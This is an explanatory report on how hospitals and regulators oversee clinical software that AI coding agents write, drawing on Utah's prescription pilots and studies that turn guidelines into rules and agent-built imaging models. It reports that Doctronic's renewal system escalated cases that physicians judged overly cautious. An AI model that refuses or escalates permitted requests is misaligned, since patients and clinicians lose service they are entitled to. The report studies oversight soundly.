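# Human oversight of machine-written clinical software: reading the code, approving changes to care pathways and monitoring them

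## Clinical software, care pathways and the meaning of autonomous deployment

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, recommendations, risk scores or suggested orders. Hospitals have used it for decades, and for most of that time programmers at record-system vendors or analysts on the hospital's staff wrote all of it. AI models can now write it too. Generated code is source code that an AI model writes, whether or not a person later edits it. Some of it comes from professional developers who use AI, and some from doctors and nurses who have never learned to program. Once the software goes live, a mistake in it can affect every patient who meets the conditions in the code. Hospitals, regulators and software makers therefore have to decide what a person must check beforehand, and how far reading the code counts as checking.

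### How a care pathway lives in software

A care pathway is the agreed sequence of tests, decisions and treatments for patients with a given condition. For suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the pathway specifies which blood tests to take, how soon to start antibiotics and when to call intensive care. On paper the pathway is a flow chart, but in a hospital most of it is built into the electronic health record, usually in separate pieces. The record is the database and screens that staff use to read a patient's history, order tests and prescribe drugs.

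Part of the pathway becomes an order set, a ready-made list of orders for one clinical situation that a doctor opens, adjusts and signs together. The boxes ticked by default matter a good deal, because a busy doctor will often leave them as they are. Another part becomes alerts, which are rules that compare what a clinician is doing with the patient's record (allergies, laboratory results, other drugs) and show a warning on the screen when a condition is met. A risk score is a number computed from the patient's data, such as the chance of deterioration in the next day. Some scores are sums of points that a nurse could add up by hand, while others come from statistical models that contain no rule a person could read.

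These parts are linked. When a score passes a cut-off, it triggers an alert that offers the doctor an order set. Someone who edits a number in one part may change what happens two steps later.

### One change, from guideline to screen

Metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, leaves the body through the kidneys, so doctors avoid it in patients whose kidneys work badly. Until 2016 the American label based its limits on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, and set them at 1.5 milligrams per decilitre for men and 1.4 for women. That April the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, based the limits instead on the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine and facts such as age and sex. Under the new limits, patients with an eGFR below 30 should not take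 the drug, and doctors should not normally start it in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45.

That is a few lines of text, but in a traditional hospital many people work on it before a prescriber sees any difference. A pharmacist or diabetes specialist notices the new label and takes it to the committee that oversees drugs, which decides how the hospital will respond. It might block the order below 30 and only warn between 30 and 45. A clinical informatician, usually a doctor, nurse or pharmacist with training in information systems, turns the decision into a specification. An analyst builds the rule in a test copy of the record. Pharmacists and testers try it on invented patients, someone with the authority moves it into the live system, and trainers tell the ward staff. Job titles vary, and in a small hospital one person may fill several of these roles.

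Much of the work is answering questions that the label leaves open. How old can the eGFR result be? What should the software show if the patient has no result? Does the rule apply to someone who has taken metformin for ten years and whose eGFR has just fallen to 41? People settle these points in meetings and emails, and each hand-off gives someone new a chance to spot a mistake.

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and revises code through tools over many steps. It can turn the label's text into a working rule, with tests, in one session. To do so, it has to settle the open questions in some way. Whether anyone reviews its answers depends on which of the old hand-offs the hospital keeps.

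### Writing, releasing and acting

People who call such software "autonomous" may mean that the AI writes the code without a person composing it line by line. They may mean that the software goes into clinical use without a person approving that particular release, which is what "autonomous deployment" means here. Or they may mean that the running software acts on patients without a clinician confirming each decision, for instance by sending a prescription to a pharmacy.

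Any one of these can occur without the others. Automated insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose every few minutes without a clinician confirming it, but they reached patients years before coding agents existed, after human engineers had written their code and regulators had cleared them. A metformin warning that a coding agent wrote overnight doesn't change a patient's treatment by itself, because the doctor who sees it can still prescribe the drug. Much of the alarm and much of the reassurance about autonomous medical AI come from applying evidence about one of these to another.

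Examples of AI writing clinical software autonomously are easy to find. *The software we deserve*, an opinion piece in Healthy Debate by a health-sciences student and a resident physician in Canada, lists tools that clinicians have made by "vibe coding", or describing what they want to an AI in plain language. They include calculators for tapering prednisone, a steroid that patients must come off gradually, and decision-support checklists that clinicians can export into the record. A prototype can cost less than 30 US dollars. The article also argues that such tools must never process personal health information, which would allow a calculator into which the doctor types the numbers but not a rule that reads the chart. Larger institutions are going further. At a panel described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The Hard Part Isn’t Vibe Coding*, John Brownstein of Boston Children's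 Hospital spoke of tools that combine intensive-care information from separate sources, and of single clinicians multiplying their output ten or a hundred times. Elsewhere, coding agents have built a whole healthcare platform. Neither the opinion piece nor the panel gave a count, so they don't show what share of the decision support in use today is generated code.

This report has no confirmed example of a hospital releasing clinical software without human approval. In both accounts of clinician-built tools, people decide whether a prototype reaches patients. Boston Children's has a governance group of clinicians and staff from IT, legal, finance and compliance that catalogues AI projects, assesses their risk and is careful about which ones move past the prototype. Brownstein said it was very easy to vibe code a prototype and "very different to have it deployed in the enterprise". Two accounts,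 one of them from an event that promoted a course on the subject, cannot show that every hospital requires approval before pathway code goes live. They do suggest that pressure builds when a clinician gets far along with a tool and then has to ask for forgiveness or favours to deploy it, which Brownstein considers the worst case. A doctor who uses a home-made calculator on the ward has in effect approved its release without a second person checking it. This is not autonomous deployment, because a person made the decision.

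### Utah's prescription pilots

The best-documented American test of software that acts on patients is in Utah. The state runs a regulatory sandbox in which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the relevant profession can suspend specified state rules for one company and one product for a limited time. The first clinical participant was Doctronic, a company whose AI system issues 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written.

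Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, drawing on a Politico report of January 2026, described Doctronic's system as renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", but also noted that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The patient confirms being in Utah, and the system checks the prescription history and asks clinical questions. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy for a fee of four dollars. The list of about 190 drugs excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injectables. Doctronic had also told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 cases, but these were urgent-care cases that the company itself had reviewed. They are only loosely relevant to deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood-pressure drug for another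 three months.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. Practitioners were still authorising every request seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

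In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 percent to a human, and physicians thought 31 percent of these escalations were overly cautious. So out of every hundred requests, physicians wanted more information before approving six or seven that the system would have renewed, and would have approved about nine that it escalated.

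The sample behind these figures was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so a question the system failed to ask would not show up as a disagreement. A second, higher figure counts the cases in which either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate, which was 97 percent. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician saw the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Officials told the state's licensing board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but the slides give neither rate.

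In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the programme. The board argued, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement because the prescriber has to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had already built many adjustments and guardrails into the pilot, and officials pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. The state was right about what was happening that April, but the board's concern about the later phases was also reasonable, since the agreement already provided for them.

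The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that in the second phase the system may send a refill straight to the pharmacist. To enter that phase, each group of medications must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, where previously a total of 250 was enough, and the office must still approve the move. Officials have also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of medications. The same document gives the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and treats any continuation as a new decision. It records no such decision, even though it already covers pilots that the state announced in October 2026. It is therefore unclear whether Doctronic is still renewing prescriptions in December 2026, and none of these accounts shows that it ever left the first phase.

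Utah now also allows AI to write new prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne treatment through an app that scores photographs of the patient's face and picks from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician (two, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy officials) reviews the prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription and physicians review it afterwards, each week. After that, they check a monthly sample of at least 10 percent. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's alert *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the company can advance only if it shows at least 95 percent agreement with the physicians and no missed "hard stop", meaning a patient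 whom the software should have blocked or referred, such as someone who is pregnant.

Whether Doctronic would pass a threshold like that depends on how one counts, since its 91 percent and 97 percent figures come from the same cases and only the second would pass. A clean record over 100 patients is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 100. That may well be an acceptable risk for acne cream, which is presumably why the state chose it.

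Three more companies hold agreements, covering psychiatric refills, refills of long-term medicines and pelvic-floor therapy, and officials told the licensing board they had about 40 more proposals to evaluate. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. As of late 2026, Utah has conditionally permitted software to prescribe without a doctor confirming each case, but the public record does not yet show this happening.

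The pilot also shows that software's actions are hard to separate from the release of new versions. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, now that physicians have found it overcautious. Such tuning produces a new version. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, has warned that once an institution has adopted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it received at the start. Physicians who check individual refills will see some effects of such a change, but they do not approve the change itself.

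### What the reviewer has to be able to do

Almost everyone in these disputes accepts that a human should review the software or its output, but they disagree about what the review must involve. Holland & Knight's second alert, *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), cautions that human review may offer no meaningful protection if it is nominal, comes late or cannot change the recommendation. For machine-written pathway software, whether the review is adequate depends on the answers to three questions about the person whose name is on the approval.

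Inspectability is whether a reviewer can obtain and read the code, rules and records that produce an output. A hospital that asks a coding agent to write a metformin rule can have all of these, but one that buys a finished product may get only a manual.

A reviewer has behavioural understanding of the software if they can predict what it will do for real patients, including unusual ones, and when it will fail. Someone can follow every line of the metformin rule and still not foresee that the laboratory reports healthy kidney function as the text ">60", which the program may be unable to compare with the number 30.

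A reviewer also needs the authority and the time to refuse. In hospitals, this depends on committees and safety officers, and on how many changes reach them in a week. Utah's staged pilots are the simplest example of the difficulty. A physician who reviews Nolla's prescriptions at the end of the week may find a bad one and can tell the patient to stop using the cream, but by then the pharmacy has had the prescription for days.

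## How AI systems turn clinical guidance into running code

AI systems currently turn medical knowledge into working decision support in two ways. In one, a language model (an AI model that reads and writes text, including program code) translates a guideline into explicit rules, much as the hospital's analyst did for metformin. A reviewer can compare each rule with the guideline sentence it came from. In the other, a coding agent writes a program that trains a statistical model on patients' records or X-rays, and clinicians then use the trained model. Because there is no guideline sentence to compare this model with, the reviewer has to examine the data, the test scores and the choices the agent made.

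### From guideline text to explicit rules

Systems that translate guidelines mostly follow the same steps. The language model extracts each recommendation and identifies the patients concerned, the conditions, the exceptions and the recommended action. It arranges these as a decision tree, in which every answer leads to another question or to an action. The tree then becomes code, and a person or a program checks the result. For metformin, the tree would branch on whether the eGFR is below 30, then whether it is below 45, then whether the patient already takes the drug. If the model misses the last question, the code will still run, but it will treat someone who has taken metformin for ten years as if they were just starting it.

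Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had clinicians grade, rule by rule, the code that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from recommendations on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer. The recommendations came from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes guidelines for England and Wales. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then defined the relations between them (a patient "has" a symptom, a clinician "offers" a scan), and finally wrote rules from these terms and relations. One simple rule is `offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice")`, where `:-` means "if". The prompts contained six worked examples, all from the pancreatic guideline. Without examples, the model failed to produce valid programs.

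The process yielded 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians rated each rule independently, after an introduction to the notation. They saw the original guideline statement, the rule in code and a near-English version of the rule. They could rate the rule as correct, medically or logically wrong, missing key information but still clinically effective, or containing something not in the guideline. A fifth category covered guideline statements that had produced no rule.

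Gupta and colleagues report that most recommendations were translated correctly, though only a small majority were for lung cancer. For that cancer, the three-step method's translations were correct 54.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 58.2 percent for a simpler method that wrote the rules in a single step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians also did not always agree with each other. Their agreement on the three-step method's rules was about 0.72 for both cancers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a translation is faithful is therefore partly a matter of judgement, even with the text and the rule side by side.

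Most of the errors were omissions. A rule might call for surveillance without naming the disease to look for, or drop the word "urgent". Under the rating scheme, such a rule can count as incomplete but clinically effective, which seems lenient when the patient may have pancreatic cancer. The model rarely invented content. The only case in the pancreatic rules was "pancreatic protocol CT", which it wrote for an ordinary CT scan. It had more trouble with the order of events. The guideline recommends a scan before the doctor drains the bile duct, and the model consistently failed to represent the draining as a separate step. It also left out some statements, such as one that every regional cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain type of scan. That omission is reasonable, since no rule about an individual patient could express the statement.

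The clinicians rated the generated rules but were not asked to review the prompt that produced them. The researchers made a mistake in one of the prompt's worked examples. The guideline text applies to people "aged 60 and over", but the example code tests whether the age is greater than 60, which excludes people who are exactly 60. The model got the boundary right in the generated version of this rule that the paper displays, but it could just as well have copied the mistake.

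The team then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. A language model turned each description into facts, and a logic program applied the rules to them. On average, 89 percent of the system's recommendations were right, and it made 77 percent of those it should have made. It missed one recommendation for all seven patients who should have received it. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors at this stage to facts that the model failed to extract or added wrongly, not to the rules. A clinician who had approved every rule could not have foreseen these errors.

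The 20 patients also triggered only about 64 percent of the rules. The logic program treats any fact missing from its input as false, so a rule for patients without jaundice will apply to a patient whose jaundice status nobody has recorded. Gupta and colleagues consider the system not yet ready for clinical use and regard expert review as necessary for any safe deployment.

### Replacing the clinicians with automated checks

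Three clinicians can grade 96 NICE rules, but probably not thousands. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models and programs to check rules drawn from a large collection of American guidelines. A language model extracts each recommendation with its target population, condition, action and exceptions, and the pipeline discards any it cannot express as a condition followed by an action. Each remaining recommendation becomes a decision tree made of tests such as "eGFR<30". A model then checks whether the tree is complete, whether every branch ends in an output and whether the guideline supports all the variables. The tree becomes a Python function, and further checks confirm that the function runs on sample inputs and agrees with the tree.

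A function can match the tree and still not match the guideline. If the model drops an exception during extraction, the function will reproduce the tree without that exception and pass every test. The only remaining safeguard is the model that compares the tree with the guideline, and this kind of omission turned out to be the most common in the NICE rules.

The consequences are limited here because the functions never advise a clinician. Shen and colleagues use them to generate exam questions and answers for training another language model. That model's average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 58.8 percent. Physicians judged the trained model's explanations, not the functions. The improvement suggests that the functions capture something useful on the whole, but it doesn't justify putting any one of them into a hospital's record system. Training can tolerate some wrong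 answers, while an error in a live rule will be repeated for every patient who meets its criteria.

Automated comparison has a similar weakness at an earlier stage, where AI agents have begun to help write the guidelines. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two agents independently extract data from the medical studies behind a recommendation, and a reviewing agent calls in a human expert when the two disagree. Experts verified 23 percent of the extractions, and the final accuracy was 98 percent. All of the remaining errors were missing numbers. The reviewing agent flagged only mismatches, so no expert looked at these gaps. A rule-writing model that later works from such a guideline cannot detect that a number is missing.

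### Should a model or a program apply the rules?

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) compared two ways of applying clinical rules to patients. The coding assistants GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rules as code, working from lung cancer guidelines and from decision trees published by other researchers. The team ran structural checks and example tests, read the code themselves and froze it before the evaluation. They state that this was not independent clinical validation, and they report no error rate for the code as the assistants first wrote it.

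In one system for planning cancer treatment, a language model reads the patient's record and fills in fixed fields such as tumour type, mutations and earlier treatment. Ordinary code then computes the cancer stage from the evidence and selects the guideline scenario that applies, for example treatment after surgery. The language model then writes the plan. The researchers tested whether the model could select the scenario as well as the code did. They gave both the same patient information and the correct stage, and compared their choices with scenarios that a program had extracted from the treating clinicians' plans. The code matched in 79.9 percent of cases. The model matched in 59.5 percent at best, when its prompt included the guideline's entry rules. Instructions to reason step by step did not increase its exact matches.

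The models in this comparison had only seven or eight billion parameters and were far weaker than the ones that wrote the code. A leading model of late 2026 might well close much of the gap. The advantage of code also varied between benchmarks. On one, its conclusions matched the guideline in 96 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the best alternative, but on a multiple-choice benchmark the two were nearly equal.

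Code also helps reviewers, however strong the model is, because the same input always follows the same path through the rules. When a plan is wrong, a reviewer can trace the error to the extracted facts, the computed stage, the selected scenario or the final text.

But the rules cannot correct bad input. When Lu and colleagues kept the rule code unchanged but replaced the fixed fields and the computed stage with a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model, agreement with the clinicians' scenarios fell from 67.0 to 24.7 percent. Even the full system, working from the record alone, identified the exact cancer stage in at most 32 percent of cases. Reviewing only the rule code in a system like this leaves the steps before and after it unchecked, and many of the errors start before the code runs.

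*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work the other way round. A language model builds the decision tree, people check it by hand against the guideline, and a model then takes each patient through it by answering a yes-or-no question at every step. The human check showed that the model sometimes miscounted when a guideline required, say, two of three symptoms for a diagnosis, and that it handled time limits imprecisely, such as symptoms that last longer than a certain number of weeks. The researchers corrected such errors by changing the prompt and generating the tree again, with some adjustments by hand.

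They then tested the system with GPT-4o, now an old model, on 323 invented patients with headache, back pain or suspected prostate cancer. It never missed a patient who needed a referral, but that is less impressive than it sounds because all 99 back-pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients needed one. The published precision implies that the system also referred more than 20 of the 30 headache patients who did not need it. It was much weaker at choosing the right pathway. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and mistaken choices and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and only 0.44 for headache, where doctors' notes are full of phrases like "no red flag symptoms".

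A language model created the invented patients from the decision tree. If the tree differed from the guideline in a way the human check had missed, the test cases would contain the same error, and the system would still score full marks. Three clinicians reviewed ten cases for each condition and found no major errors, but most cases went into the test without a clinician's review.

### When a coding agent develops a model

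Many clinical questions have no written rule to translate into code. For example, no guideline lists the pixels that make up a fracture. For such tasks, a clinician who cannot program can direct a coding agent to write the program that trains a model on examples.

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, built a system of this kind at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. The clinician describes the desired model in ordinary language, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 turns the description into a structured specification. The specification records the clinical objective, whether avoiding missed disease should take priority, and the single score used to judge whether each version of the model is better than the last. The clinician can correct it before work begins. Initial set-up took a median of less than 20 minutes, excluding time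 spent waiting for the clinician's answers.

After that the agent works alone for up to 30 rounds. In each round it makes one change to the code, trains the model for about half an hour and measures it on validation images that it has kept out of training. The agent keeps the change if the chosen score improves and otherwise discards it. Repeatedly picking the best score will favour some changes that were merely lucky on those images, so a separate test set stays untouched until the loop has finished. The agent then runs the selected version on the test set. It is instructed to report the scores as they are and not to tune the model afterwards.

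The team tried this on 12 medical imaging tasks, six with a simple goal and six with more particular requirements. The final version clearly beat the first on most of the simple tasks. A model for telling melanoma from harmless moles caught 60 percent of melanomas in the test set before tuning and 91 percent after, at a setting where it correctly cleared 80 percent of the moles. A fracture detector trained on full annotations hardly improved on its main score. The starting point was always the agent's own first attempt, so the results show that the loop works. Zhao and colleagues did not test the models against ones built by a conventional team.

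The most instructive task concerned pneumothorax, in which air in the chest causes a lung to collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so in a large collection of X-rays many of the patients with pneumothorax will already have a drain. A model that learns to recognise the tube can score well without recognising the disease, which researchers call a shortcut. Such a model will do badly on the patients for whom it would be most useful, whose pneumothorax nobody has yet found or treated.

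The agent's procedure gives little protection against this kind of shortcut. The validation images come from the same collection as the training images, so a change that makes the model better at finding drains will raise the validation score, and the agent will keep it. The internal test images come from that collection too. Testing on them can expose a change that scored well on the validation images by chance, but not a shortcut that works in all three sets.

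In Aachen, a clinician recognised the danger and asked the agent to reduce the model's dependence on drains. The images carried no labels for drains, so the agent proposed training a second model on a small public dataset to detect them, and the clinician agreed. With the resulting labels, the agent balanced the training images across patients with and without drains and adjusted the training so that the model retained less information about drains. The partial correlation between the pneumothorax predictions and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms on images with drains fell from 40 to 19 percent, close to the 16 percent expected if drains played no role.

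The model also got better at detecting the disease. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On images without drains from a hospital in Nagoya, Japan, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.90, and it improved in all the other test collections too. The agent's own detector produced the drain labels in these collections and nobody checked them by hand, so the measurements of the model's dependence on drains contain some error. But the detector did well on its own test, and mislabelled drains could not easily explain gains across several hospitals.

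This is good evidence that a clinician's knowledge can improve a model that a coding agent builds, but it covers only one shortcut, which a doctor could guess fairly easily. Zhao and colleagues point out that models can also learn shortcuts from imaging equipment, annotation habits or differences between institutions, which even experienced clinicians may find hard to spot.

The clinician did not discover the problem by reading code, and the system doesn't encourage anyone to do so. The agent is instructed to leave out implementation details unless the clinician asks for them or needs them to understand the result. By default, a clinician sees the conversation, the specification, the final scores and a user manual. The code and a log of every attempted change can be inspected, but the people directing the work approve it based on the agent's description.

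Such a description can still be useful. The sample manual for the pneumothorax model includes a warning that nobody has validated the model for patients who already have a drain. It also lists a default setting that detects only about 60 percent of cases, next to a remark that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm. A clinician doesn't need to know programming to notice the tension between that setting and the remark.

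Six clinicians tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. All six found the communication efficient and agreed that the agent had understood their goals. They were more reserved about using the resulting models on patients, and three said extensive external testing was needed first. With so few participants, the answers are best treated as first impressions.

### Letting clinicians steer between rounds

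HACHI, a system from the University of California, San Francisco, builds clinical prediction models in rounds, and a team of clinicians and data scientists reviews the results after each one. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system's agent reads clinical notes and looks for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, that predict an outcome. The finished model consists of five or ten such questions, each with a weight, and a doctor could apply it without a computer. In each review, the team sees the questions and weights, the answers that a language model extracted for individual patients, the patients whose outcomes were predicted wrongly, and the scores. A review takes one to two hours.

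One of their two projects aimed to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury, so that the others could avoid a CT scan and its radiation. The data came from 400 children with such an injury and 400 without, at two campuses of a children's hospital. The first model reached an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. When they read the model's questions, they found one about a "brain bleed", which doctors usually know about only after the scan that the model is supposed to help them decide on.

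The team had tried to prevent this. For children who had a scan, they had used only notes written before it or, from the emergency doctors' notes, only the section on history and examination. But many children had been transferred from another hospital with a diagnosis, which was in their notes from the start. Data scientists call this leakage, because the answer leaks into the information the model is meant to predict it from. The team removed all children with earlier scan results, which left 304 of the 400 cases. They also dropped a question about whether the note mentioned a certain coma scale, because a mention reflected how doctors write up a suspected injury rather than the child's condition.

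The later rounds brought up other problems:

| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Leaked diagnoses; a question about how doctors write notes | Removed children with earlier scan results; reworded the questions |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score appeared to raise the risk | Required each weight to point in the medically expected direction |
| 3 | 0.90 | AUC of 0.93 at one campus but 0.71 at the other | Gave both campuses equal weight |
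| 4 | 0.91 | AUC of 0.93 and 0.80 at the two campuses | Stopped here |

The team could have seen almost none of this from the overall score, which was highest when the model was at its worst and barely changed while they were fixing serious faults. They missed the difference between the campuses for two rounds because three quarters of the children came from the campus where the model did well. One correction, in round 3, also relied on the language model's own medical expectations to decide which direction a weight should have, and those expectations can include common medical misconceptions.

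In the second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the agent at first considered only patient characteristics, as its default instructions specified. It did not identify the type of operation as a factor that might matter more. The clinicians added surgical factors, and the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70, then to 0.73 after they asked for more precise questions. On patients from a later period, adding surgical factors raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.77, but the more precise questions did not improve it further (0.76).

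The scores depend on how accurately a language model answers the questions from the notes, and the reviewers could look at only some of its answers. The people who steered the agent belonged to the group that had developed HACHI, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another team might not have achieved similar results. Nobody has yet tested either model on new patients as they arrive.

### The stages an agent performs reliably

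The mistakes described in these projects are ones that someone found. Having an agent repeat a task whose answer is known can help show where it tends to go wrong. Wu, Fu and colleagues published such a test in September 2026, in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They used a study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The study's data and analysis code were both public. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work on the same data 27 times. It proposed research questions in nine runs, wrote and carried out an analysis plan in another nine, and carried out a plan supplied by the researchers in the other nine.

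This was research analysis, not decision support, but both require steps such as selecting the right patients and turning a written plan into code. The agent did well at the early stages. Its research questions were clinically sensible, and it chose the correct statistical framework in all nine plans. Its estimates of how long patients took to gain or lose vision were almost identical across all 17 runs that finished.

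In seven of the nine runs in which the agent wrote its own plan, it selected 5,794 eyes for the first analysis, where the original study had 5,978. The researchers traced the error to the code, which used a strict inequality at the boundary of the group, like writing "over 60" instead of "60 and over". Independent runs made the same mistake, so rerunning the agent and comparing the answers would have given false reassurance. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, the agent selected the correct number in seven of the eight completed runs.

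But a good plan did not guarantee good code. The agent's two best plans led to the worst results. One program crashed because it treated a measurement as a set of categories, although the plan had specified a continuous scale. Another included the number of injections in a formula, which the plan had expressly ruled out. The agent repeatedly made this second mistake even when the researchers supplied the plan and gave the reason for the exclusion in it. A reviewer who approves the plan and then checks only that the program runs would miss this mistake.

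In one run, the program mistakenly split the patients' histories into more than twice as many intervals as in the original. This inflated a measure of how well the analysis ranks patients from 0.749 to 0.867, so anyone who looked only at the output would have thought the faulty analysis was better. The same run reported that patients with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, which is backwards, and its written summary presented the finding with confidence. Of the 17 summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor issues and two contained errors that could mislead a clinician.

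Wu and colleagues conclude that an expert should verify the formulas, the boundaries of the patient group and the ranking measure before anyone reports results. Their error rates come from three runs per set-up and a model that stronger ones have since overtaken, so they will soon be out of date. When they later examined the code of the original study, which served as their reference, they found that several important variables violated an assumption of the statistical method. The agents had used the same method, and none of them wrote code to test the assumption in the original 27 runs. When the researchers explicitly asked for diagnostic checks in follow-up runs, the agents carried out one of the standard ones in 17 of 18 runs.

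## What reading the code can and cannot reveal

The code of the original eye study was public, but reading it would not have revealed that the patients' data violated the method's assumption. Source code specifies what a program does with its input. Reviewers need other sources to learn what the input looks like in a particular hospital and whether the output is good for the patients there.

When a hospital reports that someone reviewed the code of a generated rule, the reviewer may have had any of five things:

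1. Access: they could obtain the code that runs in the live system.
2. Reading: they could understand what each line means.
3. Tracing: they could take one patient's data through the code and work out the result by hand.
4. Prediction: they could tell what the code will do across the hospital's patients, including unusual ones.
5. Clinical validity: they had grounds to think that this behaviour is good care.

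Inspectability means being able to obtain and read the code, while behavioural understanding means being able to predict what the software will do. A reviewer may have access to the code without being able to read it, or read it without being able to predict its behaviour. Occasionally someone can predict the behaviour without having read the code, like a nurse who has worked with an alert for years and knows when it will appear. These differences also matter legally, because American rules on decision support depend partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

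### A two-line rule for potassium

Suppose that a guideline recommends potassium replacement for patients whose blood potassium is below 3.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), unless they are on dialysis. Both this guideline and the rule below are invented. Too little potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and so can too much. Healthy kidneys remove the excess, but those of a patient on dialysis do not, which is the reason for the exception. A coding agent might write:

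```
if latest_potassium(patient) < 3.5 and not on_dialysis(patient):
    suggest("potassium replacement")
```

A pharmacist who has never programmed can compare these lines with the guideline and see that they match. The pharmacist can also trace a patient through the rule and see that someone with a potassium of 3.1 this morning who is not on dialysis gets the suggestion, as intended. The rule can still go wrong in at least three ways.

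A newly arrived patient has no potassium result yet. If `latest_potassium` returns zero when it finds no result, the program compares zero with 3.5 and suggests potassium for every patient whose level has not been tested. Another patient's latest result is 3.1, but it is eleven days old and the patient has been taking potassium tablets ever since. The true level may now be 5.4, and more potassium would push it higher. A third patient has peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter. The hospital records it under a different code from haemodialysis, which filters the blood through a machine. If `on_dialysis` checks only for the haemodialysis code, the software will suggest potassium for this patient, even though the exception was meant to prevent that.

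Some of these faults are easier to find by reading the code than others. A reviewer who looks past the two lines that resemble the guideline and opens the code of `latest_potassium` will find the zero. To catch the old result, the reviewer has to notice that a date check is missing and then decide how old a result may be, which the guideline doesn't specify. Reading the code cannot reveal the dialysis fault to someone who doesn't know how the dialysis unit enters its patients in the record.

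Real rules fail in similar ways. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 American healthcare organisations. They give the example of a rule that needs a number for potassium and malfunctions when the laboratory reports "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that red blood cells in the sample burst. Other rules broke when a record system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds, or when a laboratory gave a test a new code.

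### Finding the right version and following it

A reviewer needs to read the version of the code that is actually running, which can be hard to obtain. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to order lead tests for two-year-olds. The alert stopped appearing in 2009 and resumed in 2011. The change log that staff kept by hand showed no edits to the rule since 2006. An automatic log showed that someone had edited it, but a fault in the logging software made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of edits. The researchers had to have old backup tapes restored to find out what the rule had looked like.

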